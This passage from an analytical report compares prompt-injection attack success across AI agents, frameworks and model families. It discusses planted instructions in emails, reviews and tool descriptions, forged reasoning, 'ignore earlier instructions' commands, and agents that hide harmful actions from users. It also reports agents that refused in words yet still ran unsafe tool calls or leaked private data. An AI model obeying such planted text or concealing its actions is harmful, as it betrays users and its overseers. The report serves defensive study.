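The invented agent described earlier refuses 80% of its user's harmful requests and 40% of the planted instructions it has accepted. If it always refuses in time, its direct rate is 18% and its indirect rate is about 22%. If half of its refusals come too late, the rates rise to 54% and about 29%, and the gap goes from −4 points to +25. Late refusals could therefore be one reason why GPT-5.2 has a wider gap in OpenAI's framework. Other factors must sometimes outweigh them, because Gemini 3 Pro also refuses late in Google's ADK but has a negative gap there.

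Batching can explain only some thefts. An agent that has to query a database and email the results can't put both calls in one batch, because it can't write the email until the query returns. But it can batch a $2,500 payment with other calls, because the attacker's message already contains the recipient and the amount.

Two other studies suggest that the problem can occur without batching. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a user asked an agent running Gemma 3 27B to pull a patient's record quietly, without an access request. The model refused in its text, but the log shows that the unsafe tool call in the same turn still ran. A framework that allowed only one call per reply would also have run it, unless it checked whether the text was a refusal.

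The other study, by Shahriar and colleagues, involved no attacker. An agent learned a private fact on one website and then had to choose an option on another, after the user had told it not to reveal personal details. In 1,383 sessions, the agent noted before reaching the second site that it would not share what it had learned. In 56.7% of those sessions, it then chose an option that revealed the fact. These agents had a chance to think between the two sites, so running calls in sequence does not ensure that a model acts on its own objections.

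*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) comes closest to testing the conjecture. It ran the same model on identical code repositories in two coding frameworks. Claude Code has a checkpoint before execution, while GitHub's Copilot CLI runs commands and then reports on them. Claude Code did better against one attack, where the checkpoint gave the model time to act on warning signs it had detected. Copilot CLI did better against a close variant, a result the study attributes to its security-focused system prompt. A pause before acting can evidently help, but the frameworks differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much.

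A controlled test would keep the framework and attacks the same and change only the number of calls allowed per reply, but no one seems to have published one. DTap shows that running calls in sequence is not enough to keep direct attack success low, since OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate of all eight agents.

### A framework's effect can depend on the model

StakeBench tested two models in each of two shopping frameworks, and the effects of model and framework don't simply add up. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash made planted text much more effective in NanoBrowser but not in BrowserUse. The table gives the change in percentage points for each possible swap, calculated from Wang and colleagues' rates.

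| Change | Held fixed | Direct ASR | Indirect ASR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash | NanoBrowser | +6.8 | +26.9 | −20.1 |
| GPT-5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash | BrowserUse | −15.4 | +0.9 | −16.3 |
| NanoBrowser to BrowserUse | GPT-5 | +13.3 | +11.3 | +2.0 |
| NanoBrowser to BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 | −14.7 | +5.8 |

With GPT-5, NanoBrowser is safer than BrowserUse against both direct and indirect attacks, but the order reverses with Gemini. Averaged over the two models, the frameworks' success rates for indirect attacks are similar, at 55.1% and 53.4%. A company that chose a framework from those averages would miss a difference of more than ten points with either model.

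In this shop, changing the framework mostly affected how vulnerable an agent was overall. The direct and indirect attack success rates moved in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them hardly changed. Changing the model had more effect on the gap, narrowing it by 16 to 20 points.

Malfunctions may account for about half of the interaction. Under indirect attack, Gemini's malfunction rate was 28.9% in BrowserUse but only 9.8% in NanoBrowser. Suppose that no attack could succeed in such a run, and count only the others:

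**Adjusted ASR = measured ASR ÷ (1 − share of runs that malfunctioned)**

Gemini's adjusted indirect rate is about 76% in both frameworks, while GPT-5's is 43% in NanoBrowser and 56% in BrowserUse. Switching from GPT-5 to Gemini therefore adds 33 points in NanoBrowser and 20 in BrowserUse, compared with 27 and 1 before the adjustment. For direct attacks, the adjustment also removes about half of the interaction between model and framework. It probably overcorrects, because some attacks succeed despite erratic behaviour, and one kind aims to trap the agent in a loop.

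The rest of the interaction might come from differences in the frameworks' structure (only NanoBrowser separates planning from navigation) or in their system prompts. BrowserUse's default system prompt includes this instruction about the user's request: "This has the highest priority. Make the user happy." A direct attacker's text is part of that request, while a hostile review is part of the page content. This wording might help explain BrowserUse's 92.3% direct rate on GPT-5, the highest in StakeBench.

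That is only a hypothesis. Shahriar and colleagues quote the prompt from version 0.13.1, but Wang and colleagues tested version 0.11.4, which may have had different wording. BrowserUse also had the lowest success rate for direct attacks in StakeBench when it ran on Gemini. The wording doesn't make agents reliably obedient, since Shahriar and colleagues' agents used this prompt and still gave away the private fact in 61.1% of the sessions in which they had learned one. Deleting the two sentences and rerunning the direct attacks would be an easy way to test the hypothesis.

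### From written instructions to trained tool calls

The way an agent calls its tools already seemed to matter in 2024. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 user requests with 62 planted instructions to make 1,054 test cases, and compared two ways of giving a model tools. Prompted agents received written instructions to work in the ReAct style, and the framework extracted each tool call from the model's ordinary text. Fine-tuned agents used models that OpenAI had trained to produce structured tool calls. The table gives the percentage of valid responses in which the attack succeeded, with and without an added command to ignore all earlier instructions.

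| Model | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Prompted, with command | Fine-tuned, with command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23.6 | 6.6 | 47.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 3.8 | 39.8 | 8.4 |

The command roughly doubled the success rate against prompted GPT-4 but barely affected the fine-tuned version. The prompted agents did worse even though they were instructed not to use tools harmfully. Trained tool calls separate tool results more clearly from the rest of the conversation, which may have helped the fine-tuned agents. But the training and the format changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Zhan and colleagues also gave every agent the planted text directly and ran no direct attacks, so their results don't measure the gap between direct and indirect attack success. Trained tool calls are now standard, so the contrast is mostly of historical interest.

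### One model behind many frameworks

In March and April 2026, Jain and colleagues ran a competition in which every team used the same model, GPT-OSS-20B. Participants submitted 20 defending frameworks, which could change the prompts, manage the conversation's state and process the model's output. In the final rounds, attackers beat the best defender in 5.7% of contests and the worst in 32.2%. Most teams improved on the organisers' plain baseline, which lost 29.6% of its contests.

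The 5.7% makes that team look somewhat better than it should, because crashes and other faults left it with only 438 usable contests, about half the usual number. The runner-up lost 8.5% of a full set of 882 contests. Its framework gave helpful answers to 97.8% of harmless test questions on the first attempt, so it didn't win its contests by refusing everything. Across the teams, attack success had almost no correlation with helpfulness.

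Mostly the same scenarios were easy or hard to defend, whichever framework was used. A scenario's attack success rate against the baseline had a rank correlation of 0.95 with its average rate against the other defenders. The organisers didn't report direct and indirect attacks separately, and most of the 21 scenarios involve injected text or data leaks, so the gap between direct and indirect attack success can't be calculated from the competition's results.

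A separate experiment by the same team comes closer. They added a paragraph to the system prompt telling the model to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. Successful attacks fell from 110 to 70 out of 270 contests, but the effect varied greatly by scenario. In four scenarios classed as indirect injection, such as a forged correction to a paper's review scores, successes fell from 59 to 24 out of 180. In another scenario, the attacker asks a coding assistant for help and tries to get it to reveal an earlier user's password. The attacker won 18 of 45 contests both with and without the added paragraph.

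If the password scenario counts as a direct attack, the gap is about +7 points before the change and +27 after it. One scenario is very weak evidence for a direct rate, and the goals differ between the two groups. But the pattern makes sense, because a rule about which text to trust does nothing to stop an attacker who asks for something directly.

### Keeping planted text away from the agent's decisions

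Some frameworks are designed to make planted instructions harmless even when a model would obey them. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The other extracts information from untrusted material, such as emails, and has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, it checks the data against security rules.

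Suppose an employee asks a CaMeL agent to summarise the morning's mail, which includes the outsider's request for the customer list. The first model writes a program that fetches the messages, has the second model summarise them and shows the result. Only the second model reads the outsider's paragraph, which may spoil the summary but can't add a step that sends the customer list. If the employee had asked the agent to send something to an address from an email, the outsider could still try to supply a false address, and the agent would depend on its rules to catch it.

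CaMeL gives strong protection, but agents using it complete fewer ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against injection, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's tasks. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed and the percentage of fixed attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL | Indirect ASR, no defence | Indirect ASR, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
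| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7 | 26.3 | 58.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2 | 52.6 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2 | 28.1 | 50.4 | 0.3 |

Attacks that the benchmark generated itself did no better against CaMeL. For GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL lowered attack success by about 5 points, but it also lowered success on ordinary tasks by almost 25 points. Few companies would accept that trade-off unless the agent handled something very sensitive.

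Teams of agents create another weakness. If one agent reads a hostile email and passes its conclusions to a second, the second may treat the message as a trusted request. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), every attack that succeeded against separately protected agents exploited this failure to track where information came from. The study's multi-agent version of CaMeL fixes this and cut the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero. Because the rate was already so low, the drop is weak evidence of protection against determined attackers. GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero without any version of CaMeL, but the study warns against interpreting that as immunity.

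None of this stops the salesman. His request for the customer list goes to the model that CaMeL trusts, which may write a perfectly good program for stealing it. A rule against sending customer data outside the company would block him, but it would block him in an ordinary framework too. As isolation brings the indirect rate close to zero, the gap approaches the whole of the direct rate:

**Gap ≈ P(not refused, direct) × P(completed)**

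If an agent has a direct rate of 36% and an indirect rate of 32%, the gap is +4 points. Perfect isolation would cut the indirect rate to zero and widen the gap to +36 points, without making any attack more likely to succeed. If the agent also became a third less likely to complete its tasks, as GPT-5.4-mini did, the direct rate might fall to about 24%, and the gap would still be six times as wide as it was originally. This is an inference from the design, since no one seems to have tested a CaMeL-type agent against a malicious user.

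A framework can also check for both malicious users and third-party attackers. *ToolSafe* (2026) puts a guard model in front of every tool call. The guard checks in turn whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed action is linked to a third party's attack, and whether the call is safe to run. But the guard is itself a language model that has to read the attacker's text, so it lacks the structural protection that CaMeL gives against planted instructions.

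## How the model families compare

In DTap, Claude Code resisted both direct and indirect attacks fairly well, Gemini 3 Pro did worst against indirect attacks through planted text, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worst against direct attacks from its own user. These differences may not come from the models alone, because in the overall results Claude and Gemini each ran only in their own developer's framework, and every attack had first succeeded against a GPT model. Tests with other attackers and frameworks help show which differences persist.

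### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The best comparison of model families under indirect attack is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 by planting text in 41 scenarios: 18 with ordinary tools, 15 in coding and 8 in which the agent operated a computer through its screen. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini in all 37.

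Several explanations that complicate other comparisons are weaker here. The organisers supplied the scenarios and asked providers to turn off their filters. Participants saw random pseudonyms instead of model names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. Each scenario began with a prewritten conversation that already contained the planted text, so every model received it. The harmful action was also close to what the agent was already doing, such as marking an email as read, so the ability to carry it out probably mattered little. That leaves mainly the two middle stages to explain the differences between models, namely whether a model takes the text as an instruction and whether it refuses.

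The contest added a further stage, because in most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to hide what it had done:

**Arena ASR = P(taken as an instruction) × P(not refused) × P(completed) × P(hidden from the user)**

Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the check in about 53% of those, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's reply passed in only 23.7% of such cases, so its headline rate of 0.5% implies that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini's headline rate was 17 times Opus's, but it carried out the action only about 8 times as often. The differences within the Claude family are also smaller when only actions are counted. Haiku 4.5's headline rate of 1.3% is more than double Opus's, but it carried out the action in about 3% of attempts, not much more often than Opus. A good part of Opus's lead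 comes from revealing the attack in its reply, which doesn't undo the harm if the agent has already sent the customer list.

Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, but no Google employees did. Participants are unlikely to have treated Gemini differently, because the models had pseudonyms, though the companies helped design the scenarios.

After the contest, the organisers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against the 13 models and two others. The table lists the attack success rates (%) for the models most relevant to the comparison.

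| Model | In the contest | Replayed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 4.8 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5 | 45 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not included | 16 |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | not included | 35 |

The highest replay rate was 53%, for Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The replays somewhat favour the two models added later, because they included attacks that had originally succeeded against each contest model but none made for the later two. This may explain some of Gemini's apparent improvement from 45% to 16%.

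Attacks that had beaten strong models worked well on weak ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.1, the model DTap used as its stand-in, worked more than 10% of the time on every other contest model but only 1% to 5% of the time on Opus. Claude's low rates in DTap could therefore partly reflect attacks that suited GPT models better. However, DTap's overall results used Sonnet 4.5, which was less resistant than Opus to attacks that had beaten other models.

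The success rates of the attack strategies also suggest which stage fails. Dziemian and colleagues classified the attempts by 27 strategies, and forged passages of reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. This strategy ranked in the top three against GPT, Claude and open-weight models. GPT and Claude were also relatively vulnerable to forged formatting. Both strategies disguise the source of the text, so when they succeed, the model has most likely mistaken that source. The evidence is weak, since an average attempt used four strategies and some of the runners-up were only a few tenths of a percentage point behind.

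### Capability and reasoning as predictors

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's success rate in the Arena with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31 (p = 0.3), so higher-scoring models tended to be slightly harder to hijack, but chance could easily produce a correlation of that size. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini.

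Within a family, the more capable model is sometimes safer. Opus 4.5 was safer than Sonnet 4.5, which was safer than Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models show the opposite order. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, planted text succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the most capable of the three, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These differences are small, but they count against any simple rule linking capability to safety.

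Evidence on the effect of reasoning is also limited. The organisers turned reasoning off for most models but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Gemini was the most vulnerable model in the contest and Haiku the most vulnerable Claude model, so reasoning doesn't guarantee safety. Kimi K2 offers the closest to a controlled comparison: replayed attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without. The true benefit may be larger, because only the reasoning version faced attacks tailored to it by people. However, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes Kimi K2 Thinking as a separately released model. If it was also trained differently, the five-point difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

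### GPT: two meanings of "direct"

Every GPT agent in DTap had a positive gap, but OpenAI's own figures seem to give a negative one. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol has 99.99% robustness against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The indirect figure comes from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card. The corresponding attack success rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, a gap of −2.9 points.

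The definitions in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whose appendix covers GPT-6 Sol, explain the conflict. The card defines a direct prompt injection as a user's attempt to override instructions from the system prompt or the developer. This is close to the goal hijacking of 2022, and the user doesn't have to ask for anything harmful. OpenAI tests disguised harmful requests separately, as jailbreaks. The indirect test covers malicious instructions in third-party content. Both injection figures are averages over the defending model's responses, so neither measures the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

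The table shows the published robustness scores as failure rates, with the gap under each meaning of "direct". The jailbreak column is an unweighted average of OpenAI's five categories (two on biology, two on violence and one on cybersecurity). Rates are percentages, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | User overrides instructions | Jailbreaks | Planted text | Gap, overrides | Gap, jailbreaks |
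|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05 | 71.0 | 3.77 | −3.7 | +67 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01 | 14.6 | 2.87 | −2.9 | +12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.21 | −0.2 | +4 |

For all three models, whether direct or indirect attacks succeed more often depends on which test counts as direct. The jailbreak test is closer to the example of the salesman asking for the customer list, but it scores whether the model gave unsafe assistance, while DTap scores whether an agent completed a harmful action. OpenAI also had attacking models write the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the 71.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence about ordinary use.

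Still, the pattern fits the DTap results. GPT models up to 5.6 rarely let a user override the developer, but they often failed to recognize disguised harmful requests. A weak refusal stage is therefore the most likely cause of their positive gaps. The evidence is moderate because two quite different sets of attacks support this explanation, but neither separates refusals from other failures on the same agent tasks. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that later training fixed much of this weakness and also improved resistance to planted text.

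OpenAI's injection scores call for some caution because the company trains its production models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also uses GPT-Red to generate the attacks in these evaluations. An outside test by Gray Swan, which ran the Arena, found a smaller improvement. On 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's 2026 contests, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, roughly a threefold reduction, compared with eighteenfold in OpenAI's own test. The version of Astra in the outside test also had safeguards switched on, so training may not explain all of the improvement.

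Easy tests can hide such differences. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update published in August, a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on an older set of known injections, as GPT-5.5 Instant had before it. OpenAI has since retired this kind of test because recent models get nearly everything right.

OpenAI also attacked dots, its always-on personal agents, which run on Astra. GPT-Red refined malicious emails using the agent's responses to earlier ones, but none of its 2,638 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation, mostly where the user had given the agent very broad permission or the attack combined several channels. OpenAI changed the agent's confirmation rules and reports that this fixed the problem in the scenarios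 it retested.

None of these scores reliably predicts how a model will do on another benchmark. In *ANGLER*, the web-agent benchmark described earlier, 32.5% of the "direct prompt injections" succeeded against GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model than GPT-6 Sol. A reader who knew only OpenAI's 0.01% figure would have expected almost none to succeed.

### Claude: low rates, but only for a given attacker

Claude models resisted planted text in several tests. Attacks on the three Claude models had some of the lowest success rates in the Arena, and the family was again the most robust in the replays. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 later achieved the best result to that point on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. The Arena results make it unlikely that the Claude Code framework alone explains the low success rate of indirect attacks on Claude in DTap.

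That resistance varies much more than the ranking does. The next table shows results for Claude Opus 4.5 as the attacker applies more pressure. The last three rows come from a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Arena, all attempts | 0.5 |
| Arena, replayed successful attacks | 2.5 |
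| Very strong attacks, one attempt | 4.7 |
| Very strong attacks, ten attempts | 33.6 |
| Very strong attacks, 100 attempts | 63.0 |

Some scenarios must be much easier to attack than others, because if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time instead of 63%. In the same test, rates for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached as high as 92%. Claude kept its lead, but a 63% success rate wouldn't reassure a company facing a persistent attacker.

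The success rate of injection attacks also varies with the setting, even for one version of one model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Both the interface and the reasoning setting differ between these results, so they don't show that extended reasoning made the model more vulnerable.

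Refusal is the obvious explanation for the low success rate of direct attacks on Claude. Anthropic tests malicious users separately from injection, and it reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. DTap offers some support. In its workflow domain, direct attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded at similar rates in OpenClaw and Claude Code, so the low rate doesn't seem to depend on Anthropic's own software. But the evidence is only moderate, and Claude's refusal rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the tests described earlier.

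There is strong evidence that Claude resists instructions planted in the text it reads, probably because it is better than other models at telling whose instructions they are. The harmful actions in the Arena often looked routine, so ordinary refusals of harmful content would have been little help. This explanation is an inference from the Arena's design. The evidence about the stage at which Claude resists is weak, because the published results don't separate instructions that were ignored from those that were recognised and refused.

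### Gemini: a problem with particular channels

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the Arena. Attacks on it succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer-use scenarios and 8.9% of the time with ordinary tools. Without the computer-use scenarios, it would still have been the most vulnerable, but by a smaller margin.

Attacks using planted text succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time in the Arena replays, compared with 55.7% in DTap. Much of the difference may come from where the attackers planted the text. In the Arena, they put it in data that an agent reads, such as messages, web pages and code comments. In DTap, they also used tool descriptions and skills. When they planted text only in data, the DTap success rate was 26.7%, much closer to the Arena's.

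This gives moderate support at best to the earlier explanation that Gemini 3 Pro gives tool descriptions and skills too much authority, because the two studies also differ in their attacks, scoring and frameworks. If the explanation is right, the weak stage is P(taken as an instruction), mainly for material that came with the agent's tools. A general tendency to follow instructions from any source would have produced a higher success rate for the Arena's attacks.

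The negative gap doesn't look like a trait of the Gemini family. Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of +17 and +23 points in the two shopping frameworks of StakeBench, where attackers could plant text only in reviews and product information. Gemini 3 Pro's negative gap was measured in one framework, Google's ADK, with attacks that included many tools and skills. Chen and colleagues write of "Gemini-based agents" in general, although their overall results include only one such agent. Running Gemini 3 Pro in OpenClaw on the same attacks would show how much of the reversal is due to the model.

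### DeepSeek and other open-weight models

Weak refusal by DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the best-supported explanation in this comparison. In the OpenClaw framework, direct attacks succeeded 59.6% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 38.6% against GPT-5.2 and 28.9% against GPT-5.5. The three models completed between 78.5% and 86.3% of ordinary tasks, so neither the framework nor general competence accounts for the difference, which leaves refusal as the remaining explanation.

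*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) supports this with a separate test, in which low-skill attackers bypassed the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. One public jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked without changes.

If DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused only 2% of DTap's direct requests and completed the rest as reliably as ordinary tasks, its direct attack success rate would be about 82%. The measured rate was 59.6%, which suggests that DTap's attacks were harder to complete or less well disguised than the jailbreaks. The model also had the highest indirect rate of the three in OpenClaw, at 41.7%, and poor refusal could contribute to that too.

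CAISI measured both kinds of weakness in older DeepSeek models in 2025, but in separate tests. NIST, CAISI's parent institute, reports that agents running DeepSeek R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as those running US frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulated environment. For jailbreaks, BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied 94% of the time, compared with 8% for the US models, also a ratio of about 12.

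Equal ratios between models can still produce different gaps between attack routes. If the US models followed 3% of planted instructions, a figure invented for illustration, DeepSeek would follow 36%, and the difference between jailbreaking and hijacking would be +5 percentage points for the US models and +58 for DeepSeek. Even these differences wouldn't be true gaps between routes, because they compare harmful answers in conversation with actions taken by agents.

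The result also doesn't show that open weights cause the problem. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* lists the US group as GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. Chen and colleagues claim that closed models are much better aligned against direct misuse than open ones, but their own figures are less clear. GPT-5.2, a closed model, had a direct rate of 58.8% in OpenAI's framework, almost the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's in OpenClaw. The open GPT-OSS-120B had a rate of 46.5%, lower than GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 in the framework all three shared. In Syed and Yasaei's paired test, the gaps of open-weight models ranged from −10.5 to +42.2 points, so whether a model is open-weight seems to predict very little about its gap.

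CAISI's later reports on Chinese models don't update the comparison between direct and indirect attacks. Its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covers capability and censorship, and its evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro covers capability and cost. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when asked, but this is evidence of weak refusal only for direct requests.

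### Is it the training?

Dziemian and colleagues infer that a model's family and training recipe matter more for robustness than its raw capability. Their results support the claim about family, since models from the same developer tended to have similar attack success rates, while models with similar science scores had very different ones. The Arena also controlled unusually well for provider filters and attacker effort.

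But the contest never varied training, so "training recipe" means whatever a developer's models have in common, including their original text data, their size, the format in which they receive messages and any special training against injection. Meta-SecAlign had such special training, yet Dziemian and colleagues describe the open-weight group it belonged to as generally less robust, so special training evidently isn't enough to make a model robust.

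Outside the Arena, differences in the number of attempts, safeguards and frameworks can be large enough to hide differences between model families. Extra attempts raised the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.7% to 63.0%, whereas the range between models in the Arena was 8 points. Safeguards around Claude Opus 4.6 cut the success rate after 200 attempts on a graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%. Moving GPT-5.2 between frameworks changed its direct attack success rate by 20 points. A ranking of families from one test can therefore be informative, but comparing a Claude figure from one test with a Gemini figure from another is almost useless.

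OpenAI's results come closest to a before-and-after comparison. OpenAI expanded its training against automated attackers between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Astra failed less often than Sol against overrides, jailbreaks and planted text. Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so simple memorisation is a less likely explanation. However, Astra is also a more capable model, and the published comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training.

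Laboratories disclose too little for outsiders to take the question much further. OpenAI names its automated attacker and describes the general method, but gives only broad categories for its training data. OpenAI says GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna used the same types of data and training as Astra. Yet by Cross's figures, planted text succeeded 2.87% of the time against Sol and 4.20% against Luna, compared with OpenAI's figure of 0.21% for Astra. Either small differences in data or training matter a great deal, or something else does, such as model size. The published descriptions are not detailed enough to tell which.
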